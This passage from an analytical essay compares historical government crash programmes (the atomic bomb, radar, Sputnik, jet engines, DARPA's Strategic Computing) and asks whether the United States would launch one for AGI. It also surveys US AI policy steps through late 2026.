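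The memorandum also argues for racing Germany to the bomb, though it had no information that anyone there had thought of one. It reasons that a German bomb was possible because the data were public. No shelter would withstand such a weapon, so the best reply would be a counter-threat with a similar one. The memorandum concludes that Britain had to start at once, since it would be too late once Germany was known to have the bomb.

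Frisch and Peierls's paper reached the government quickly. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, their colleague Mark Oliphant passed it to Sir Henry Tizard, who headed a government committee on air warfare, and Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to convene a group. This group, later code-named the MAUD Committee, first met on 10 April 1940. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, so Thomson used them as consultants.

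The committee's report of July 1941 was much closer to a plan than anything the Americans had. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years. The report also picked one method of separating the uranium. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence to the committee's high credibility with Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt. Oliphant travelled to the United States that summer and pressed the case in person.

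The estimate changed Conant's mind. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him in September 1941 saying that he had argued for shelving uranium work until after the war. Now that he had plans for a definite weapon, he concluded that "we must do it first". He had known for more than a year that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might want one, but he supported racing to build one only when he thought it could be finished in time to affect the war.

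The British figures were too optimistic. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a physicist's analysis, finds the one-pound estimate far too low, though the reasoning behind it was fundamentally sound. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the first test came four years after the MAUD report, not the two it had forecast. The American reviewers who had ruled out a bomb before 1945 were right about the date. Their forecast had not persuaded Bush to act, but he responded almost immediately to the less accurate British one, which predicted a weapon during the war.

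The US government still committed in steps. On 9 October 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible but not to go beyond research and development, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. In November, the National Academy's third review broadly confirmed the British conclusions and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. The whole project eventually cost about $2 billion. In January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt returned the review with a note reading "OK".

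In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* of 9 March, Bush (1942) reported that he had expedited the work "in every way possible", and he wrote in the attached summary that he thought a bomb was possible in 1944. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was of the essence. He approved pilot plants on 17 June and gave their construction to the Army, which set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August. He approved the detailed plans for full production on 28 December. The British estimate got the project moving before the United States entered the war, but nearly all the money came after, so the effects of the estimate and the war are hard to separate.

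### Why Germany stopped and the Soviet Union waited

German officials had as much warning as American ones. The chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Ministry about nuclear explosives in April 1939, and that autumn the Army's ordnance office took over much of the country's fission research. Yet Germany was not the first to start a crash programme, which suggests that awareness and war were not enough to produce one.

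By early 1942, however, Army Ordnance had concluded that a weapon was not close. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, it decided to keep the uranium work at laboratory scale rather than expand it to the industrial scale that a serious attempt to build a bomb required. That June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the physicists in search of new weapons. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* recounts that Werner Heisenberg, who led the research, told the military delegation he was sceptical.

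Accounts differ on how long German researchers thought a bomb would take. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* reports that they expected isotope separation to take at least five years, while other accounts put their estimate for the whole project at three to four. Either figure was too long for a government that needed weapons for the campaigns it was already fighting. In a memoir quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Heisenberg recalled that the government let reactor work continue "only on a modest scale" and gave no order to build bombs.

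Postwar recollections need some caution because Heisenberg had reasons to play down his part in a Nazi weapons project. Historians still argue over whether the physicists deliberately held back. PBS rejects the claim that Heisenberg and his colleagues slowed or diverted the research, but says that most of them did not push very hard either. Under either interpretation, officials believed a bomb was possible in principle, and their experts did not tell them they could have it soon.

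The regime was willing to gamble on new technology. According to PBS, it committed resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project to its long-range rocket. Army Ordnance had hired the young engineer Wernher von Braun in 1932, and by October 1942 his team had flown the rocket later known as the V-2. The rocket's backers could show launches and a development schedule, while the uranium scientists had neither a working reactor nor a way to enrich uranium.

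The Soviet Union faced a different obstacle, the German invasion. Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the bomb project from internal British discussions of the MAUD report, according to the Department of Energy, so Moscow had access to much the same case that persuaded Bush. But in late 1941 German armies were approaching the capital. The American censorship scheme, which Smyth praises for stopping publication, also helped alert the Soviets. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that papers on fission had vanished from foreign journals, which suggested to him that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb.

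Stalin approved a small atomic programme, and in early 1943 Igor Kurchatov began to build a laboratory in Moscow. Stalin greatly expanded the effort on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when he put a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Hiroshima had removed any doubt that the weapon worked, and the end of the war had freed the people and materials to copy it. Both happened in the same month, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

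Britain's experience also shows that a government can believe a weapon is feasible and still lack the means to build it. British scientists were the first to produce a convincing estimate that an atomic bomb could be built, and their government believed it, but the country could not pay for a full programme while fighting for survival. It sent scientists to join the American effort instead and did not test its own bomb until October 1952.

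### Two fast responses: radar and Sputnik

Britain's radar programme began in early 1935, when an Air Ministry official asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that this would take far too much power, but that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect it. Watson-Watt set this out in a memorandum on 12 February. Two weeks later, he and Wilkins used a BBC transmitter at Daventry to detect a bomber eight miles away.

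The Treasury approved £60,000 for the first five stations that December, and a full chain of about twenty in August 1937. Britain was at peace throughout, but the threat was clear because nobody had a good defence against bombers. Each step was also cheap, and the ministry had just created a committee under Tizard to look for such ideas. Because of that committee, Oliphant could send Tizard the memorandum that Frisch and Peierls wrote five years later.

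The American response to Sputnik looks faster still. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States launched its own on 31 January 1958, founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) on 7 February, and opened the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on 1 October, less than a year after Sputnik.

In one sense, though, this was one of the slowest cases in the table. In May 1946, RAND told the US Army Air Forces that a satellite was feasible and warned that the first one would affect world opinion about as much as the atomic bomb had. The government did not approve a satellite project until 1955, and then gave it modest priority. It could respond within four months of Sputnik because the Army already had a suitable rocket, which is why the table dates the working product before the commitment.

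President Eisenhower also learned little from Sputnik. American Heritage notes that he knew, as the public did not, that the United States was ahead in missiles. The new agencies were created more because of alarm in Congress and the press than because of a new strategic assessment. A dramatic event can therefore force a government to act even if its leaders have not changed their minds. Founding an agency is easier than speeding up a technology. NASA took over thousands of staff and several laboratories from an older body on its first day, but the crash programme to land on the Moon did not begin until President Kennedy decided on it in 1961.

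### Two slow responses: jets and rockets

Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, took his design for a jet engine to the Air Ministry in late 1929. The ministry consulted its turbine specialist, A. A. Griffith, who found an error in the calculations and judged the idea impractical. Whittle patented the engine in 1930 but let the patent lapse in 1935 because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee. Private investors then backed him, and his first engine ran in April 1937, but the ministry did not order an engine for flight until the summer of 1939. The resulting aircraft flew in May 1941, almost two years after a German jet did.

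The first refusal was defensible, because the alloys of 1929 could not withstand the heat inside such an engine for long. The delay after 1937 is harder to excuse, because by then the ministry could have watched the engine run. But a trusted expert's early verdict still counted against the engine.

The American physicist Robert Goddard had even less success. He demonstrated small battlefield rockets to the US Army in November 1918, but the Army lost interest after the armistice days later. When the Smithsonian Institution released his report on reaching extreme altitudes in January 1920, *The New York Times* mocked him for thinking a rocket could work in a vacuum. He flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 and relied mostly on private grants. His secrecy also kept other engineers from building on his work.

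The US government began to fund long-range rockets seriously in 1944, as the V-2 entered the war, and gave an intercontinental missile top priority only in September 1955. The delay probably did the country little harm. The V-2 carried about a tonne of explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, so it was a poor return on an enormous investment. Long-range rockets became decisive once they could carry nuclear warheads, which Goddard could not have promised in 1920. A government that ignores a technology for decades may be right about what the technology can do at the time.

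### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones?

War sped up some government responses and slowed others. The Second World War made the American government willing to spend $2 billion on an atomic bomb that might not work. But it also made the German government unwilling to wait several years for a bomb, delayed the Soviet project, and kept Britain from building its own. War wasn't always needed for a government to act, since Britain committed itself to a radar chain before the war began. War seems to shorten the time governments will wait for a technology to become useful, which helps projects that promise results soon and hurts the rest.

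Governments have more often acted quickly after a visible demonstration, as they did after the Daventry radar test, the launch of Sputnik and the bombing of Hiroshima. But a demonstration is not necessary, since the United States committed itself to building the atomic bomb six months before anyone had achieved a chain reaction. It may not be sufficient either, given the slow response to Whittle's jet engine.

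The clearest difference between the fast and slow cases is whether officials had a credible estimate that the technology would work. Roosevelt's government did little while its advisers said only that a bomb was conceivable, and acted once a British report gave a size, a method and a date. Britain likewise moved on radar after Wilkins calculated that radio waves could detect aircraft. In the slow cases, the officials' own experts were doubtful, as Griffith was about the jet engine and Heisenberg about the bomb. The Soviet Union is the main exception. It had the British estimate and still waited, but it had far fewer resources to spare and had got the estimate from spies.

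A trusted messenger matters mostly because officials cannot check such an estimate themselves. Einstein was the world's most famous scientist, and his name got Sachs a hearing but very little money. Bush was less famous, but he had direct access to the president, controlled research funds and had been a sceptic himself. The MAUD scientists had a similar advantage because their government had asked them to investigate.

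Eight cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered, and several factors usually occurred together. But the cases do suggest that the belief premise should not treat "decisive" and "attainable" as one belief. Governments often believed that a technology would be decisive years before they believed it was attainable, meaning that they could have it within a period they cared about. When they held only the first belief, they usually did no more than set up a committee.

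An AGI equivalent of the MAUD report would have to specify what to build, what it would cost and when it would work. Frisch and Peierls could base their estimate on physics that a few measurements would confirm or refute. Nobody has identified a comparable quantity to estimate for AGI, and experts' forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. A striking demonstration could prompt a government to act without any estimate, as many writers think the Go-playing program AlphaGo did in China.

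### Races against rivals who were not racing

Two of the best-known American crash efforts responded to threats that were largely imaginary. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global risks, compares them by looking at Szilárd, who pushed for the atomic bomb, and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), a later version of the argument, calls such efforts mistaken "sprints".

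Szilárd and most of his colleagues wanted the bomb because they feared Hitler would get it first. But by the summer of 1942, just as Roosevelt was approving the first plants, Germany had decided against a crash programme. The Allies did not learn this until an intelligence mission followed their armies into Europe in 1944. The US project took 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product that year. The Bulletin article argues that better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. It also accepts that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew.

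The missile gap followed a similar pattern. In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in intercontinental missiles, which might let it destroy the US bomber force in a surprise attack. A 1961 National Intelligence Estimate found that the Soviets had four, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The article says that dissenting estimates from the Army and Navy had been sidelined, and that the resulting sprint brought these missiles sooner.

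The missile programme is weaker evidence of acceleration than the atomic bomb. It had already had top priority in the United States for two years when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before any American test had succeeded. The imagined missile gap probably had more effect on how many missiles the United States built than on when the first one flew. Fear of Germany, by contrast, helped to create the atomic bomb when no other country was close to having one. Even the Soviet bomb of 1949 depended partly on secrets stolen from the American project.

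These cases are a reason to check whether a rival is really racing. They also support the motive premise of the claim about AGI, because they show that unfounded fear can lead a government to speed up. An accurate picture of China's plans might remove the reason for an American AGI project, but the United States could start such a project without having that picture.

A government project to develop a strategic technology may continue after the original reason for it disappears. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay by the pseudonymous American writer Gwern, criticises the leaders of the Manhattan Project for not asking, once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious rival projects, what they would do with a nuclear monopoly. They finished the bomb, which gave every other major power a reason to want one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning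 that Germany had given up its bomb project, and almost nobody followed him.

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. The first Soviet atomic bomb came several years earlier than American analysts expected. A government that learned only from the missile gap might dismiss a real competitor.

### What is wrong with arguing from famous successes?

Tomasik's examples of state breakthroughs, including the Manhattan Project, were all programmes that succeeded. A simple calculation shows how misleading it can be to consider only successes.

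Suppose that, over a century, scientists bring a government 100 ideas for decisive technologies. It starts crash programmes for ten of them (10%), and four of those programmes (40%) succeed. Historians write many books about the four successes, and a reader who knows only those cases will overestimate how often governments act on such ideas and how often their crash programmes work.

Large failures are easy to find. From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew under nuclear power, and state AI programmes such as Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Pentagon's Strategic Computing missed their main goals. A count of crash programmes also leaves out weapons that states understood and then gave up, an omission with the opposite effect. Ideas that a government rightly ignored are even harder to find. Few people remember the death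 ray, for example, and it is mentioned mostly at the start of histories of radar.

Wellerstein describes a case in which the selection was partly deliberate. After the war, the US government slipped Einstein's letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report, because it was useful to associate the bomb with a famous pacifist. This helped establish the story that a warning from a genius led straight to the Manhattan Project, a story that leaves out the two years in which the warning led to very little.

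The table above has a milder form of the same bias. Every technology in it eventually worked, so it can show how long governments took to act on warnings that proved correct, but not how often they act on warnings in general. An unbiased test would list the ideas that experts brought to governments, regardless of what happened next, and count how many led to a crash programme. It would also have to record how each idea looked at the time, because an official in 1930 had no way of knowing that the jet engine would work and the death ray would not.

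## Do states with strong defence-technology records move first?

Britain acted quickly on radar partly because the Air Ministry had just created a committee to look for such ideas. Since the Second World War, some states have made similar arrangements permanent. If these arrangements work, those states should notice the importance of AGI sooner than others and act on it first.

These arrangements are the core of a defence-oriented technology strategy. The strategy is about how a state organises technology development, so it differs from proposals to favour defensive technologies over offensive ones. China and Israel have their own versions, but the American one has the longest record in AI.

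### How the strategy turns a threat into research

The best-known examples are the US offset strategies, which used better technology to make up for a rival's larger numbers. In the 1950s, the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the size of the Soviet army. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal, so the Pentagon turned to sensors, precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft. The history of stealth shows the usual steps:

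1. **Threat assessment.** In the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, Soviet-made missiles shot down many Israeli aircraft. American planners feared the same losses over Eastern Europe.
2. **Risky research.** In 1974 DARPA asked aircraft makers whether they could build a plane that radar would barely detect. Lockheed flew a small test aircraft in December 1977.
3. **Procurement.** The Air Force ordered an operational version in 1978 and eventually bought 59. Such orders are rarely guaranteed in law, but companies invest in factories and staff because they expect them.
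4. **Transfer to industry.** Lockheed kept the skills it had gained and used them in later aircraft. In other fields, civilian firms benefited too. Missile and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made in the early 1960s, until the chips were cheap enough for ordinary customers.

The first stealth squadron was ready in 1983, about nine years after DARPA's question.

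DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers, who usually stay only a few years, pay universities and companies to try things the armed services would consider too uncertain. Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, note the agency's reputation for success, which rests on advances in computing, electronics, robotics and stealth. Like a list of famous crash programmes, this reputation reflects the successes people remember more than the failures.

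### Why a leading military may adopt slowly

Inventing a weapon is only part of the problem, since an armed force also has to change in order to use it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains who manages this with what he calls adoption-capacity theory. It has two variables. Financial intensity is the amount of money a state needs to adopt an innovation, and it tends to be lower when civilian industry already makes the parts. Organisational capital is the ability to change recruiting, training and operations. Combining the two gives four kinds of innovation:

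| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads quickly | Flexible organisations adopt it (suicide bombing) |
| **High cost** | Rich states adopt it (nuclear weapons) | Very few states adopt it (aircraft carriers) |

The theory predicts that when an innovation is costly and disruptive, most states will drop out of the competition, ally with the leader or look for a cheaper way to counter it. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* gives the example of navies that bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead of carriers.

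A strong record can be a handicap with this kind of innovation. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that the British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. But it was also the best in the world at using battleships, so it wanted the carrier's planes mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own.

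Under this theory, developing AGI would resemble developing nuclear weapons, in that it would cost a great deal but a state could pay for it without changing how its army fights. Using AGI throughout the armed forces would probably require new careers, training and a new chain of command, as aircraft carriers did. A rich state with a proud military might therefore fund AGI quickly but take longer to use it.

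The theory is less helpful for predicting who would move first, because it deals with how innovations spread after someone has introduced them. Horowitz's 2018 article is also mainly about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. He comments briefly on AGI, and thinks one country is unlikely to get far enough ahead to lock in its lead before others catch up.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure flexibility. Horowitz uses the age of terrorist groups, reasoning that older organisations are more rigid. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, his critics argue that size is a better measure. The Pentagon is both old and very large, so it should find change difficult by either measure.

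### Why early military leadership may matter little

Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2021) that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and delivers its full benefits only after other technologies have changed to suit it. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the plant. Electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s, about four decades after the first practical dynamos.

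Armed forces were also slow. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who did more than almost anyone to bring electricity into the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". He also complained that most men who became skilled in electrical work left the Navy for civilian jobs.

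Ding and Dafoe conclude from this history that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a broad civilian industry. They test the idea on Russia, whose military tried hard to lead in electricity before the First World War. The military sponsored research, trained scientists, pressed for a domestic industry and bought more electricity than any other customer. This approach comes close to a defence-oriented technology strategy and had some early successes. Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to study Russian electric mines, and Russian forces jammed Japanese radio in 1904.

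These successes did not spread. Russia had no leading electrical companies, so it imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers, and the war cut off the supply. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers in the battle.

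Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the whole difference. To check this, Ding and Dafoe compare the two countries' submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones, so general backwardness cannot easily explain why it fell so far behind in electricity. The evidence is limited to one country and one comparison, and even the submarines depended on German engines.

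Ding has since made a similar argument about whole economies. He holds that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries, and that dominating a few new sectors matters less. If so, a government that rushed to build the most advanced AI might gain less than one that trained many ordinary AI engineers.

Ding and Dafoe expect AI's greatest military effects to take until about the 2050s if it follows electricity's timetable. This comparison may not hold for AGI, because a shortage of skilled people was one reason electricity spread slowly, and AGI would itself supply skilled labour. An intelligence explosion could also give one state a decisive strategic advantage before a rival's broader industry had time to matter. Anyone who expects these things has reason to value being first more than Ding and Dafoe do.

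### Strategic Computing: an early attempt at machine intelligence

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, is a direct test of the American record in AI. The Pentagon was well placed to pursue AI because it had been the largest American funder of advanced computer science since the early 1960s, according to Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020). In 1981 its panel of civilian science advisers ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s.

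Japan, however, was the first to launch a national programme, ahead of the Pentagon, even though its defence sector was modest. Its Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and aimed to build a new kind of computer for AI within about ten years. A civilian ministry, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, ran the project for commercial purposes.

Japan's Fifth Generation project made it easier to win support for the American programme. Japan was an ally, but many Americans feared that it would overtake them in high technology, and the Reagan administration was already keen on ambitious military research. DARPA had its own reasons for wanting faster computers, so Japan's project was probably more of an opportunity than a cause. The episode still gives some support to the motive premise, since fear of a rival helped secure the funding.

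#### What DARPA promised

DARPA's plan was a pyramid in which better chips and computers at the bottom would support programs for vision, speech and language, and these would lead to machine intelligence at the top. The plan relied most on parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build a broad base of technology and let uses emerge from it, but Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted to choose military applications first and let them drive the research. Congress would fund only concrete objectives and milestones, so DARPA rewrote the plan to follow Cooper's approach.

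Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists a DARPA project for each service: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA chose these projects partly because they would intrigue the services. The plan sent to Congress in October 1983, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, anticipated "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out long-range attacks.

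Such promises won funding but tied the research to a timetable. Each layer of the pyramid depended on breakthroughs in the layers below, so a delay in one could hold up everything above it.

#### What it delivered

The main technical problem was that systems did not work outside the setting researchers had built them for. A vision system that could steer a vehicle was no use in a factory. DARPA had also wanted a general expert system, a program that could apply the rules of human specialists in many fields, but nobody built one. Speech recognition and language understanding went better, and both had military and commercial uses.

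Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, thought the general goal had been too ambitious from the start and turned to narrower military tools. Congress then cut DARPA's budget by $47.5 million. A plan for a second phase reclassified "machine intelligence" as "software", but DARPA never released it. The original AI goals had disappeared by 1990. Japan's project ended soon afterwards. It had produced working parallel computers but no commercial success.

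Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that most of the programme's veterans believed it had made a historic contribution to computing, though they disagreed about its goals and achievements. DARPA had commissioned this history but later withdrew its support. Its officials worried that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one. Even so, nobody disputes that the programme failed to produce general machine intelligence.

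Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use the word "runway" for the stage at which the remaining problems are defined well enough for a crash programme to succeed. They think DARPA had the early belief that the claim about AGI requires, but was wrong to believe it had reached the runway.

Strategic Computing was also much smaller than a crash programme, costing about $100 million a year. A programme that took the same share of gross domestic product as the Manhattan Project and Apollo did at their peaks would have cost roughly $17 billion a year in the mid-1980s, 170 times as much. Strategic Computing's failure therefore does not show what a crash programme could achieve once the science was ready. In the 1980s, more money would probably not have been enough, because the neural networks behind later progress needed far more data and computing power than anyone had.

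### The Pentagon returns to AI

DARPA kept funding AI on a smaller scale, sometimes with results that reached the public. DARPA says its PAL programme developed software assistants for military commanders. A company that grew out of this work created Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. DARPA also held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004. No team finished, but five completed a new course the following year, and Google later hired several of the engineers.

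A broader military effort began in November 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for a third offset strategy. China and Russia now had precision weapons, and the Pentagon hoped to regain its lead partly through AI and autonomous systems. By then companies were well ahead. Neural networks had transformed image recognition in 2012, and in January 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a British company that openly aimed to build AGI.

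The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse video from drones, and the first algorithms were in use in the Middle East by the end of that year. Horowitz explains that Maven was comparatively easy to adopt because it sped up an existing task without threatening the status of pilots or changing how the services worked. It also used methods that companies already understood, since finding a vehicle in drone footage is much like tagging objects in holiday photographs.

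Relying on companies meant that they could withdraw. Google worked on Maven, but thousands of its employees objected, and in 2018 it announced that it would not renew the contract. Other contractors took over. The Manhattan Project could also have lost a supplier this way, but that supplier would not have been one of the few organisations at the front of the field, as Google was in AI.

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 and released an AI strategy early the next year. *Killer Apps*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2019, warned that talk of an arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe systems. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre and several other bodies into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

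Spending changed more slowly than organisation. In 2018 Horowitz saw a gap between what American officials said about AI and what they bought. The US Navy had tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously. The Navy then chose a drone that would refuel piloted planes instead of developing the X-47B into an armed aircraft. The British Navy had made a similar choice a century earlier, when it used carriers to support its battleships.

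None of these efforts was an attempt to reach AGI. Levin and Maas found in 2020 that the United States and China were largely interested in AI below human level. They saw no sign of a secret AGI project and thought that one would have produced persistent rumours. Lack of money does not explain the absence of a project. They cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, cost $12 million. The F-35 fighter programme costs about $16 billion a year, enough for more than a thousand such training runs.

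### Does a good record predict early or competent action?

The American case suggests that states with strong defence-technology records take an early interest in AI but do not necessarily act early on AGI. The Pentagon funded AI research decades before most governments took notice, and in 1983 it tried to build general machine intelligence. But when deep learning began to succeed, companies saw its potential first. Until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Pentagon mostly treated AI as a set of useful tools. Its disappointment with the 1983 effort may have made it cautious, though it may also have shared many researchers' doubts about AGI.

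A state's success with a new defence technology seems to depend more on the problem than on the state's record. DARPA and the Air Force did well with stealth, which had a clear military purpose and a measurable test of success. Project Maven also had a narrow task. Strategic Computing had neither a settled method nor a good way to tell how far it was from its goal. An AGI project would have the same weakness if nobody could say what remained to be done.

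A leading military can also be slow to adopt a new technology it already knows about. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that the American and European defence establishments have become rigid and missed the shift to drones. He reports that Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. In December 2025, the Pentagon published a plan to increase its production to 300,000 by 2027. Ukraine could make that many in a month or less. This is an opinion essay, and Ukraine has the urgency of a country under attack, but the example fits Horowitz's warning that leaders tend to protect what they already do well.

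A state's success with bombs and rockets carries over only partly to AI. Only governments would buy atomic bombs, so the state could set the goal, control the materials and keep the results secret. AI companies have many other customers, so the Pentagon can shape their plans through purchases alone only if those purchases are very large. It must also compete with their salaries to hire the same engineers. Threat assessment, the first step, is harder too, because a rival's progress in software is much less visible than an aircraft carrier under construction.

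The direction of technology transfer has also changed. The military paid for the invention of stealth and industry learned from it, but with Maven the military learned from industry. A state that relies on industry in this way can still move early by supporting or directing its companies, but its record of building weapons is a poor guide to how well it would do that. Experience with large physical projects may be more useful, since AI also needs data centres, power stations and chip factories.

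## What has the United States done as awareness of AGI has grown?

Much of US AI policy since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 has concerned data centres and chips. By December 2026 the US government had made data centres easier to build, bought more AI for its armed forces and several times changed its policy on which chips China could have. It had not announced or openly funded a project to build AGI.

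The table groups the main steps by kind of acceleration. The last column shows whether each step concerns AGI or, as is far more common, AI in general.

| Date | Step | Kind of acceleration | About AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tighter export controls on AI chips | Denying inputs to rivals | No |
| October 2023 | Biden's order on AI safety | None (mainly reporting rules) | No |
| October 2024 | Biden's national security memorandum | Military adoption; clearing obstacles | No |
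| November 2024 | US-China Commission's call for an AGI programme | Funding development (proposal only) | Yes |
| January 2025 | Biden's order on data centres | Clearing obstacles | No |
| January 2025 | Trump's repeal of the 2023 safety order | Clearing obstacles | No |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Clearing obstacles; military adoption | No |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Funding development (AI for science) | No |
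| December 2025 | Permission to sell H200 chips to China | The reverse of denying inputs | No |
| December 2025 | Defence act for fiscal year 2026 | None (a committee to study AGI) | Yes |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on voluntary testing of new models | None (oversight) | No |
| 5 June 2026 | Memorandum NSPM-11 | Military adoption | No |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | None (self-regulation) | No |
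| 30 September 2026 | Project Agincourt | Military adoption | No |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | None so far (coordination and a report) | No |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on renting restricted chips abroad | Denying inputs to rivals | No |

### Biden's orders

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 leaned more toward restraining AI development than speeding it up. It required developers to notify the government of any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had needed at that point, and to share the results of their safety tests. To collect this information, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that presidents normally use to give military orders priority.

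The Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot explain why the restrictions began. The department tightened the rules a year later.

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. Its full title, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, covers American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and AI safety. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that under this approach the government tested frontier models through a civilian standards body, and only if the developers agreed. In January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden also offered federal land for very large AI data centres, to be built at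 the developers' expense.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that systems fitting the term "AGI" would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. His colleagues may not all have agreed, and the Biden administration had little time left to act on such a view. Still, it chose chip controls, building sites and voluntary tests over a state project.

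### The call for a Manhattan Project

The most explicit proposal for a state project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. In November 2024, the commission's top recommendation in its annual list was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

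The commission proposed two main measures. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to fund frontier development through multi-year contracts with leading private AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give the AI industry a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for industrial orders, which obliges suppliers to fill the industry's orders before others. The rating could help even a well-funded company if it was waiting for transformers or turbines.

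Congress passed a defence act the following month without creating such a programme, and had still not created one by early December 2026. But the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to study paths to AGI, assess what rivals were doing and plan how the department might adopt and govern AGI. The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

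Congress's requirement to study AGI is closer to the uranium committee of 1939 than to the Manhattan Project. It is evidence for the belief premise, because Congress considered AGI plausible enough to plan for, but it doesn't fund AGI development.

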